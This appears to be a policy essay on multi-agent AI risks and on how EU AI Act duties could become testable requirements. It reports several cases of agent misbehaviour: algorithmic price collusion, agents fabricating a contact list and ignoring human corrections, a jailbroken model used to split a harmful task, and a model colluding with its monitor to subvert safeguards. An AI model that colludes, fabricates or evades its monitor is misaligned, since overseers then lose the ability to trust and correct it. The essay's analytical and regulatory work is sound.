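# Turning multi-agent AI risks into tests, documents and coordination that regulators can check across providers

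## Risks between AI agents, and what makes a requirement checkable

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm that arises from interactions between AI agents and that examining each agent alone cannot reveal. It matters more as companies hand purchasing, customer service and scheduling to agents, because those agents will increasingly deal with agents owned by others. Official texts have begun to name the risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to evaluate in a model. Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, that the named risks still need to be turned into tests, documents and ways for companies to work together, above all where an interaction involves several companies.

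### Agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model that answers a question once. The loop needs software around the model to turn its output into actions, such as a search or a payment, and to feed the results back in. The software may also pause when a person has to approve the next step.

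Different companies often supply these parts. The model provider develops the underlying model. The system provider builds the agent application around the model and places that application on the market. The deployer uses the agent under its own authority, with its own permissions, settings and data. Nugteren gives the example of Claude Code, a coding agent in which an application for developers is built on Anthropic's Claude model, and users control how they configure and run the agent. Anthropic is both the model provider and the system provider there, but a firm that buys a customer-service agent may get the application from one company that uses another company's model. How an agent behaves towards other agents depends on the model's tendencies, the application's tools and message formats, and the permissions that the deployer grants.

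### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the usual source of terms for failures between AI agents. It sorts these failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the researchers created the clash on purpose, so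 these rates are not evidence of how often today's agents miscoordinate. The experiment still shows that agents can fail together even when each correctly follows its own convention.

Conflict occurs when agents with competing goals harm each other or third parties. Hammond and colleagues formally define it very broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives in which one agent could have done better without another doing worse. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants do this, other diners can't find a table even though the restaurants are half empty.

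Collusion is cooperation against the interests of others. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that adjusted to competitors' prices. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Reid and colleagues, citing work by the same lead author, put the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. These algorithms were far simpler than today's agents and had no explicit communication channel, so the evidence for collusion is the margins. When a rule forbids agents to "collude", the word describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and an auditor who looks for intent may find nothing to examine.

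Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as general capabilities improve, but conflict and collusion could get worse because more capable agents pursue clashing or harmful objectives more effectively. The evidence on miscoordination is less encouraging so far. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested how well pairs of models solved mazes together. Pairing OpenAI's o3 with a weaker model lost much of o3's advantage, even though o3 could veto bad moves. The order of speaking also mattered. With GPT-4.1 mini as the partner, the average score was 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

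Those models date from 2025, but *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) supports the same conclusion for eleven models and isolates the cause better. It compared two agents that each held part of the information with a single agent that had to merge both parts. Merging accounted for little of the lost performance, and between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to work together, even though they were copies of the same model. Changing only the instructions recovered a substantial fraction of that loss, which suggests that system providers can reduce the problem without waiting for a new model.

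### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. This works for some purposes, such as two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a designer can in principle find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Cooperation offers no such guarantee because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, it usually has many good solutions that are incompatible with one another, like driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent can learn one solution, pass every test its provider sets, and still fail to coordinate with a partner that has learned another.

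Interaction also creates behaviour that testing one agent alone never triggers. Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so a small error or odd interpretation can spread and grow. Reid and colleagues note that such failures often take many rounds to emerge. Nugteren cites the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. One sell order set off self-reinforcing reactions among trading algorithms and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, even though no individual system malfunctioned.

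Nugteren also cites an experiment in which researchers combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, and obtained vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% with either model alone. Nugteren attributes this solely to the interaction of two safe models. Hammond and colleagues explain in a fuller account that an adversary split the harmful task between the models, and that the Llama model was jailbroken, meaning somebody had already bypassed its safeguards. The result shows that separate safety tests miss dangerous combinations, but it concerns deliberate misuse and doesn't indicate how often well-meant agents fail by accident.

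### Where one organisation's view ends

These failures are much easier to catch when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can test the whole arrangement before use, read every log and switch everything off. Failures still happen, though. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which one operator runs agents built on several companies' models. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. But the operator could at least see the chat and the files, work out what had happened, and step in.

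When an interaction crosses a provider boundary, passing from one provider's systems, records and control to another's, each company sees only its own agent and the messages that arrive from outside. It cannot inspect the counterparty agent (the other organisation's agent), put that agent into its own test environment, or pause it. Reid and colleagues grade deployments by how much governance the agents share, and as shared governance decreases, any single company can apply fewer of the controls.

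Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that few firms deliberately connect agents to one another, even within a single organisation. Walmart uses agents from a company named Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers, so purchases with an agent on each side remain a near-term prospect. However, Reid and colleagues warn that companies that designed their service agents for human customers may already be dealing with customers' agents without knowing it.

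### An invented purchase

The following case is invented, but its central fault comes from Reid and colleagues, who point out that a message field labelled "deadline" can have different operational meanings for the two sides of a deal.

A manufacturer needs 500 units of a part by 14 May. Its purchasing agent, which runs on model A, sends an order with the deadline field set to 14 May. That field means the arrival date in the manufacturer's system but the dispatch date in the seller's. The seller's agent, which runs on model B, so accepts the order and books a three-day delivery service with collection on 14 May. The delivery company's agent, which runs on model C, confirms the booking. The units arrive on 17 May, and the manufacturer's assembly line stands idle for three days.

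No agent broke a rule. The purchasing agent ordered the right goods for the right date, the seller's agent met the deadline as its system defined it, and the delivery agent kept to the agreed three days. This is a case of miscoordination because all the parties wanted the goods to arrive on time, though they may have bargained over the price. A shared message format did not help because it specified the field's name but not its meaning. If each agent has its own model provider, system provider and deployer, nine organisations each hold some of the information about what happened.

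### What an auditor needs

A checkable requirement specifies what the auditor examines, by what procedure, what record the company keeps, and what counts as passing. If a regulator responded with a rule that "agents shall not miscoordinate", an outside auditor could not check compliance, because the rule specifies none of these. A good test of the wording is whether two auditors working separately from the same record would reach the same verdict.

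The rule fails on every count, and the purchase shows what a repair could look like. The numbers here are illustrative.

| What the requirement must fix | "Agents shall not miscoordinate" | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Does not say which agents, or in what kind of interaction | The joint outcome when a purchasing agent deals with seller and delivery agents that other companies built, on orders containing a term that the parties' systems define differently |
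| Procedure | None | Before each release, the system provider runs 200 simulated orders with at least three seller agents and three delivery agents |
| Record | None | The provider keeps all messages, the version of every agent and the simulated arrival dates for two years |
| Pass mark | None, since any late parcel might count as miscoordination, or none might | In at least 198 of the 200 orders, the goods arrive by the buyer's date, or the purchasing agent queries the ambiguous term before it commits to buy |

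The test has to specify both the number of orders and the pass mark, because agents do not behave identically every time. If the orders are independent of one another, a purchasing agent that fails one order in twenty on average has about a 0.2% chance of passing this test. One that fails one in a hundred would pass about two times in three. A regulator who cannot accept one late delivery in a hundred therefore needs a longer test. The wording "shall not miscoordinate" gives regulators and providers no way to debate how strict the test should be, because it specifies neither a number of orders nor a pass mark.

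A checkable requirement is not necessarily useful. A duty to keep a file titled "multi-agent risks" would be easy to audit, but it would not have made the 500 units arrive any sooner. The version in the table also has a weakness, because it requires other companies' agents. The purchasing agent's provider cannot compel a competitor to supply one, and if the provider builds imitations instead, the quality of the test depends on how well it guesses the real agents' behavior.

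### Four views and what divides them

There are four main views on how to set such requirements. The first is that the EU AI Act already contains the necessary duties, and regulators mainly have to explain how they apply between agents. Nugteren largely takes this view, but also wants the European Commission to consider adding agents above some threshold of autonomy to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The second view builds on that proposal and holds that the law should change, because many agents fall outside its present categories. The third is that the details should be left to standards that industry writes and auditors check agent by agent. The fourth is that the duty should fall on the operator of the marketplace or network where agents meet, because the operator can bind everyone who enters and can watch more than one side of a deal.

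The late delivery raises four questions that are behind much of the disagreement. Could a test before release have predicted what agents from three providers would do together? What could any of those providers have documented about an interaction it did not control? Could an investigator have used the three companies' records to trace the delay to two meanings of one word? Would the companies have shared those records willingly, or does somebody need the power to require them to?

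## Using the duties already in the EU AI Act

The first of the four views needs little or no new law. The AI Act already requires companies to look for risks before release, inform whoever uses their product, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. Nugteren, a Mila fellow who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, relies mainly on European Commission guidelines and harmonised standards to spell out what these duties mean when agents interact. The Commission can request harmonised standards from the European standards bodies. Once the EU has cited these technical standards in its Official Journal, companies that follow them are presumed to comply.

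### The case for building on existing duties

The Commission can issue guidance quickly. It published draft guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 8 May 2026 and approved the final text on 20 July. The Act itself took more than three years, from the EU's first proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Amendments can be faster. The Digital Omnibus, which changed the Act in July 2026, took about eight months from proposal to law. But its purpose was to lighten the burden on companies, and an amendment that added duties would probably meet more resistance.

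Nugteren's central rule is that each party should be responsible for what it can see. A model provider knows its model well but rarely sees where it is deployed. It should therefore document what it knows about the model's behaviour towards other agents and disclose where it has done no multi-agent testing. System providers and deployers know which tools an agent has and which outsiders it deals with, so they should be mainly responsible for testing it in that environment.

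One of Anthropic's experiments supports this division. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Claude ran a vending machine badly at first, then did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses came from dealings with people rather than with other companies' agents, but they show that a good result in one setting guarantees little about results in another.

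Nugteren also wants pilots before standards are written. The methods for testing interactions and identifying agents are still immature, so a standard written today might lock in a poor test. But waiting for better evidence is also risky, because networks of agents will be harder to govern once companies depend on them. To avoid both problems, companies and regulators would try out a test or an investigation procedure on a small scale, revise it, and write it into a standard only when it works.

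Nugteren leaves cartel-like collusion to competition law, and some risks in energy, healthcare and finance to the rules for those sectors.

### Which agents the duties cover, and from when

Most of the Act's duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The purchasing agent in the late-delivery example fits neither description, so most of the duties below would not apply to it. Some proposals would address this gap by making autonomy itself a trigger for high-risk status.

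Another invented case does fall within the high-risk rules. An employer uses a screening agent that interviews applicants by chat, and one applicant lets a personal agent from another company answer. The applicant's agent has a privacy setting that stops it from explaining gaps in employment. The screening agent treats any application with an unexplained gap as incomplete and rejects it. Each agent does what its provider designed it to do, but the employer turns away people who took parental leave.

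The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Under this reading, many general office agents would be high-risk unless their providers advertised them for a narrower range of uses.

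The same draft, from May 2026, also covers combinations of agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and this extends to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. The AI governance company Enzai adds that components lose exemptions they would have had on their own. If the employer added a second agent to check references, the two would therefore count as a single high-risk system. The applicant's agent would not be part of that system, because it works for the other side and shares no high-risk purpose with the employer's agents. Nugteren likewise says that the draft in general doesn't cover risks between agents under separate control.

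The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the transparency duties in Article 50 since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have separate rules. Nugteren treats the postponement as extra time to get multi-agent rules right. The postponement also means that no regulator can enforce the duties that matter most to this view until December 2027.

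### Risk management, instructions and use

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. All this assumes that the provider has access to the relevant system. The screening agent's provider can freely vary the CVs and questions, but it doesn't have the applicant's agent. Nugteren accepts that no provider can test against every possible partner. She also thinks providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as interactions between agents become normal.

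Agents that learn from their interactions make Article 9 harder to apply. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Nugteren reads as a discrete event, such as an update, but an agent with a memory can change a little after every conversation. She wants guidance on when such learning counts as a substantial modification. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

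Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover the system's characteristics, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Nugteren objects that a provider cannot document behaviour that arises only when its system interacts with systems it does not control. The recruitment case suggests that this is only partly true. The provider could have warned the employer that its own agent rejects applications with unexplained gaps, although it could not have predicted how many applicants' agents would refuse to explain them.

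Article 26 then requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The employer can watch only for problems it knows about from the instructions or its own experience, and its logs contain only its side of the exchange. Nugteren also points out that, before buying an agent, a deployer has no standard way to specify how the agent should coordinate with others or what it should log, or to verify this later. She proposes that the Commission's AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency write templates for such purchases.

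### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 applies to many systems that are not high-risk. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the best evidence so far of what guidance can do for agents. They apply this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy goods, including agents that work through other agents. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts.

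The second disclosure goes beyond the wording of the Article, which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies it by the need for transparency about who delegated authority and who answers for the consequences. Guidelines can therefore add a lot to a short provision, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that disclosed that its agent was an AI system, but not whom it acted for, could argue in court that it had complied.

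The guidelines are less useful for interactions between agents, because they exclude background calls between AI systems if the outputs are not meant to reach a person. In the late delivery, the three agents could exchange orders and confirmations without having to disclose to one another that they are AI. However, a provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. An agent that writes to a company's service desk often cannot know whether a person or another agent will read the message, so a cautious provider would have it disclose that it is AI in either case. If the reader is another agent, it would benefit from the disclosure too, although it could not verify it.

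Nugteren complained that the draft of these guidelines did not address outputs that several agents shape together. The final text partly addresses this by saying that an agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on outputs from other AI systems. Nugteren wanted the agent to tell its user that other systems contributed, and which ones, but the wording concerns the agent's disclosure of itself and does not clearly require this.

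### What model providers owe

Article 53 requires model providers to document their models and to tell the companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. This information is shared only within a single supply chain, so the screening agent's provider receives documentation about the model in its own product but nothing about the model behind the applicant's agent.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model usually falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published in July 2025,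 explains how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Nugteren cites the Code as proof that the EU already has something to build on, but its text is weaker than she describes on two points. She says that it requires signatories to evaluate propensities for collusion and miscoordination, and that the mitigations it requires include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents.

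Signatories must always assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of these is a multi-agent risk. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and in analysing them they draw on an appendix of potential sources, including multi-agent ones. Appendix 1.3.2 lists "colluding" with other AI systems, along with mis-coordination and conflict, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists interactions with other AI systems.

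The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set and extends its definitions to grammatical variants, so the definition also covers "include" in the appendix. A signatory therefore can't drop collusion from the sources it considers, but it may consider collusion and conclude that no systemic risk follows.

That conclusion would often be easy to defend. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The German petrol stations' algorithms raised margins without any advanced capability, so a signatory could argue that price collusion is not specific to advanced models. But the Code also treats speed and chain reactions as signs of a systemic risk, and a rapid cascade among agents would show both, which gives Nugteren's reading some support.

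Once a signatory has identified a risk, it must run evaluations that are at least state of the art and match the model's expected use. These may cover the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so the Code does not necessarily require a propensity test for collusion. Such a test becomes hard to avoid if the signatory uses a second AI model to monitor the first and counts this among its safeguards against loss of control. The signatory must then test how well those safeguards work, including whether the model can subvert them, and colluding with the monitor is an obvious way to do so. However, the signatory may have built both models, in which case the test would not involve another company's model.

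| Stage in the Code | What a signatory must do | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Consider collusion, miscoordination, conflict and interactions as possible sources of systemic risk | A finding that any of them creates such a risk |
| Testing | Evaluate the model for the four specified risks and any others it has identified | Tests with two or more agents, unless an identified risk or a safeguard calls for them, and in most cases tests with other companies' models |
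| Setting limits | Define when each identified risk is acceptable | A limit on collusion or miscoordination as such |
| Reducing risks | Adopt appropriate safety mitigations | Identifiers, communication protocols or incident monitoring for agents |
| Reporting | Describe how it identified risks, and its assumptions about how others will build the model into systems | An explicit statement that it did no multi-agent testing |

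The entry on reducing risks is based on Measure 5.1, which requires "appropriate" mitigations. Its examples are joined by "and/or", and the seventh is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents". A signatory that uses no such agent techniques can comply through other mitigations.

An auditor with access to a signatory's report could therefore check whether the signatory considered collusion and how it reasoned. The auditor would struggle to fail a signatory for testing too little, because the Code doesn't specify how many trials to run, which partners to test with or what counts as a pass. The strongest basis for demanding better tests is the Code's state-of-the-art requirement. If good interaction tests became established for an identified risk, signatories would have to match them without any change to the Code's text.

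### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72(2) comes closest to a multi-agent duty. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, "where relevant", to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. Each provider does this with its own data, so the screening agent's provider might notice that more applicants refuse to explain gaps, but it could not tell whether people had changed their behaviour or one popular personal agent's settings had changed. Nugteren notes that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share such findings when a problem spans several systems.

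Guidance could at least make the duty easier to check by defining "relevant". For example, it could treat the analysis as relevant for every system that exchanged messages with outside agents during the year. An auditor could use the logs to check whether a system had done so, provided that the system can detect when it is communicating with another agent.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This works best when one system caused the harm. In the recruitment case, the screening agent's provider might report a breach of anti-discrimination law, but the provider of the applicant's agent has no such duty to report if that agent is not high-risk. A provider of a systemic-risk model would report to the AI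 Office instead. So the authorities could receive an incomplete account even if every company complied.

Signatories to the Code must also report the chain of events that led directly or indirectly to an incident and analyse its root cause. But they do so only to the best of their knowledge, and where information is missing, they record that it is missing. When an interaction involves agents from different providers, the missing information may well be the counterparty agent's side.

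The Commission's guidelines on Article 73 were still a draft when Nugteren wrote, and she found no mechanism in them for users, researchers or civil society to report what they observe. These outsiders may be the first to notice a pattern that no single provider can see in its own logs. She cites a January 2026 Tech Policy Press article titled *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. For the largest models, the Code partly fills the gap in outside reporting, because signatories must inform third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to them or to the authorities.

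### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the high-risk requirements into procedures that companies can follow. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them, and Nannini and colleagues reviewed the drafts as they stood in January 2026. Neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category, since both aim to be neutral about technology, but the drafts do address some features of agents. The risk management standard for Article 9 requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and the cybersecurity standard covers the dangers of letting a system use tools.

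These are features of a single agent. In early 2026 only the standard on quality management had completed public consultation. The other main drafts were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether they addressed interactions between different providers' agents. Nannini and colleagues quote a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

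The timetable is tight for Nugteren's approach. The standards were already late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, gives their delay as one reason for the changes. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. Pilots that began after the Omnibus would have only a few months to influence these texts, so the pilots' results would more realistically feed into a later revision or guidelines.

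Guidelines are the more promising channel. In early 2026 the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, but by the end of July the Commission had addressed them in two documents. The Commission also plans guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, and others on how the Act divides responsibility along the value chain. The guidelines on high-risk requirements would be a natural place to explain what Article 9 requires for agents that interact with unfamiliar agents.

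### Whether an unknown counterparty agent is foreseeable

Such an explanation would have to settle the hardest question for this view, which is whether a provider can foresee harm from a counterparty agent that it has never seen and that may not exist when its own system goes on sale. The answer is not obvious, and it matters because Article 9 covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

The best argument that a provider can foresee its agent's encounters with other agents is that it needs to foresee only the type of encounter, not the particular agent. A carmaker knows that there will be other cars on the road, even though it doesn't know who will drive them. Nannini and colleagues say the provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider whose list includes exchanging messages with outsiders can foresee that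 some of those outsiders will be agents. Shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent exist to let agents communicate with each other, and Reid and colleagues warned that firms may already be serving customers' agents without knowing it.

The legal texts mostly support making providers account for the conditions in which their systems will operate, including interactions with other AI systems. Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include uses that result from such interactions. Under the Code, signatories that know of settings where companies already use similar models must test their own model in those settings, unless they can rule out a similar use. Under the Commission's Article 50 guidelines, a provider that cannot identify its agent's encounters in advance must still choose a design that works in every encounter of the likely kind. The same reasoning would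 suit Article 9.

The first of two serious objections is that Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. A provider cannot fix another provider's agent. But it can often change how its own agent responds, so this limit excludes fewer risks than it seems to. For example, the screening agent could pass unexplained gaps to a human recruiter, no matter which agent left them unexplained.

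The second objection is stronger. Knowing that an encounter will happen does not tell a provider what will go wrong. The manufacturer's provider could foresee dealings with sellers' agents but not that one of them would read "deadline" as a dispatch date. EU lawmakers also sometimes require more than foreseeability. Under the Omnibus's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, a provider whose system is not intended for that purpose is liable only if the outcome is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and adequate safeguards are missing. That wording doesn't govern Article 9, but a similar requirement could exclude some failures between agents, which can depend on the exact pairing and may not recur on a second run.

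On balance, the encounter is foreseeable for any agent that communicates freely with outsiders. Broad types of failure are also foreseeable, such as two systems defining a term differently, but the particular failure often is not, so guidance would have to list the types that every provider must examine. Nugteren lists three: competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and coordination with systems that pursue different objectives. She asks providers to consider these "systematically", which could mean a two-page memo on each to one auditor and hundreds of simulated conversations to another. Article 9 already requires thresholds but leaves the provider to choose them, so the guidance would also need to specify the kinds of partner to test with, the number of trials and the minimum result.

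Even a good list would go out of date, because what a provider can foresee depends on what has already gone wrong elsewhere. Once someone publishes a failure, other providers can hardly call it unforeseeable. But if ten providers each see the same failure once and don't share it, each can plausibly treat it as an isolated accident, and Article 9 doesn't require them to share their findings with each other.

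## Changing the law for autonomous agents

Guidance can explain the AI Act's duties, but it cannot extend them to companies the Act leaves out. In the late delivery case, the high-risk duties apply to none of the three agents. Supporters of the second view therefore argue that lawmakers have to change the rules. Some want an agent's autonomy to be enough to make it high-risk. Others want to rewrite liability law so that somebody pays when several companies' agents cause harm together.

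### Harm without a regulated purpose

Suppose a dozen hospitals use agents to order routine supplies. A distributor's stock of a common antibiotic runs low, and each hospital's agent orders a little extra as a precaution. The distributor's agent responds by raising the price and reporting lower stock, so the hospitals' agents order more. Within a day the largest hospitals have months of supply and the smallest have none.

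The case is invented, but the feedback loop resembles the one behind the Flash Crash. Annex III does not list ordering supplies, so no provider has to assess this risk, monitor the interactions or report the shortage, even though the Act exists partly to protect health. The Commission's draft guidelines on combined systems don't change this, because the agents serve no high-risk purpose, separately or together. Nugteren otherwise prefers to build on existing duties, but accepts that interpretation alone cannot cover risks of this kind.

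Providers of the most capable models have duties however their customers use them. But Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code of Practice gives no guidance on how to reduce harm that arises only when agents interact, or on whether model providers are responsible for it.

The gap follows from the Act's reliance on intended purpose. CERNAI (2026), a group at the University of Pavia, explains that the Act treats AI systems as products and bases the risk analysis on what each product is for. That suits a tool that ranks CVs better than an agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The European policy committee of ACM, the computing society, likewise called the EU's rules insufficient for agents and asked for continuous oversight (*Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025).

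### Autonomy as a trigger

Nugteren discusses two proposals to close the gap. The Future Society argued in 2025 that agents create risk in new ways, by acting on their own, using tools and coordinating with one another, and that this may warrant an update to Annex III. Staes-Polet said in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk that previewed the think tank's report, that it was an open question whether agents qualify as high-risk under the present law.

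In 2025, Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo of the University of Bologna went further and proposed a "Risk Jump", under which a system that reached a high degree of autonomy would automatically count as high-risk, whatever field it was used in. The hospitals' ordering agents and the manufacturer's purchasing agent could both count as high-risk under this rule.

The Act already contains a version of this idea for models. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether regulators designate it as posing systemic risk. The Risk Jump would apply the same reasoning to the finished agent. This makes some sense, because the tools an agent can use depend on the application and the deployer.

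### How far a delegated act could go

Nugteren hopes to achieve much of this through Article 7, which lets the Commission amend Annex III by delegated act. The Commission drafts and adopts the amendment itself. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period, and the amendment takes effect if neither objects. This would be far quicker than passing new legislation.

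The power to add high-risk uses is narrower than Nugteren suggests. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the high-risk list, sets out two conditions for adding a use. The use must fall within one of Annex III's eight areas, and its risk must equal or exceed that of the uses already listed. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

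A delegated act could therefore add agents that negotiate pay with an applicant's agent, because employment is one of the eight areas. It might also cover the hospitals' ordering agents, if the Commission treated medicine supply as part of access to essential services. It could not cover a manufacturer that buys parts, and it could not enact the Risk Jump, which would apply regardless of area. Parliament and the Council would apparently have to amend the Act itself for that. The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas until August 2028.

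The risk condition is also hard to meet. The Commission requires a demonstrable risk comparable to those already on the list, and does not consider technological novelty or public concern enough. For its review, it sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mostly on media reports, and set aside those with only hypothetical harm. It flagged debt-collection systems and mental-support chatbots, among others, for further monitoring, but not agents as such.

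A shortage like the one at the hospitals might never enter such a database as an AI incident, because each hospital would see only its own orders and journalists would report it as a supply problem. So the Commission would need evidence of harm between agents before it could add the duties most likely to produce that evidence. Its review covered incidents only up to May 2025, and the next review, due in 2026, could have different findings if it covers agents that companies have deployed since.

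### What an autonomy threshold would miss

Nugteren warns against treating autonomy as something an agent either has or lacks. An agent may act only when someone prompts it, or it may start work long after the original instruction. Agents also differ in what they can access, from just a search engine to bank accounts and email.

| | Harmless tools | Sensitive tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts only when prompted** | Looks up a supplier's address | Pays an invoice when a manager tells it to |
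| **Starts work on its own** | Sends a summary of trade news every morning | Reorders and pays for parts whenever stock runs low |

A threshold based on initiative would cover the news agent but not the agent that pays invoices, although a mistake by the invoice agent could cost far more. Nugteren wants regulators to consider how an agent's initiative and tools combine.

Even the combination is a poor guide to multi-agent risk, because it leaves out how much an agent interacts with other companies' agents. The German petrol stations' algorithms could do little more than change prices at their own pumps, yet margins rose. A coding agent that works all night inside one company's systems has far more initiative and more dangerous tools, but it may never interact with another company's agent. A general autonomy threshold would probably cover the coding agent but could easily miss the pricing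 algorithms.

A rule adopted by Spain's data protection authority suggests a better design. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, an agent should not combine three properties without human oversight: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects individuals. The rule grew out of work on preventing attackers from stealing data through hidden instructions and was not meant to address collusion or miscoordination. But it can apply to interactions between agents, because messages from a counterparty agent are untrusted input. An auditor could also check each property from an agent's settings, which can't be done for "a high degree of autonomy".

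A rule for multi-agent risk might cover any agent that can both make binding commitments to outside agents and spend more than €10,000 without a person's approval. Regulators could check this, but the rule would have gaps. Companies could split large orders, which a cap on total daily spending would address. Deployers also often set the spending limit after the provider has classified the system, so the law could require the provider either to build in a limit or to treat the agent as high-risk.

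High-risk status would give the purchasing agent's provider a duty to manage risk, but no right to test with the seller's agent. The recent Omnibus contains a partial precedent for such a right. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the amended Article 25(2), a company that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for such a use. These duties run along a single supply chain. Lawmakers could write similar duties for companies whose agents meet as buyer and seller, but guidelines could not create them.

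### Agents that change after their assessment

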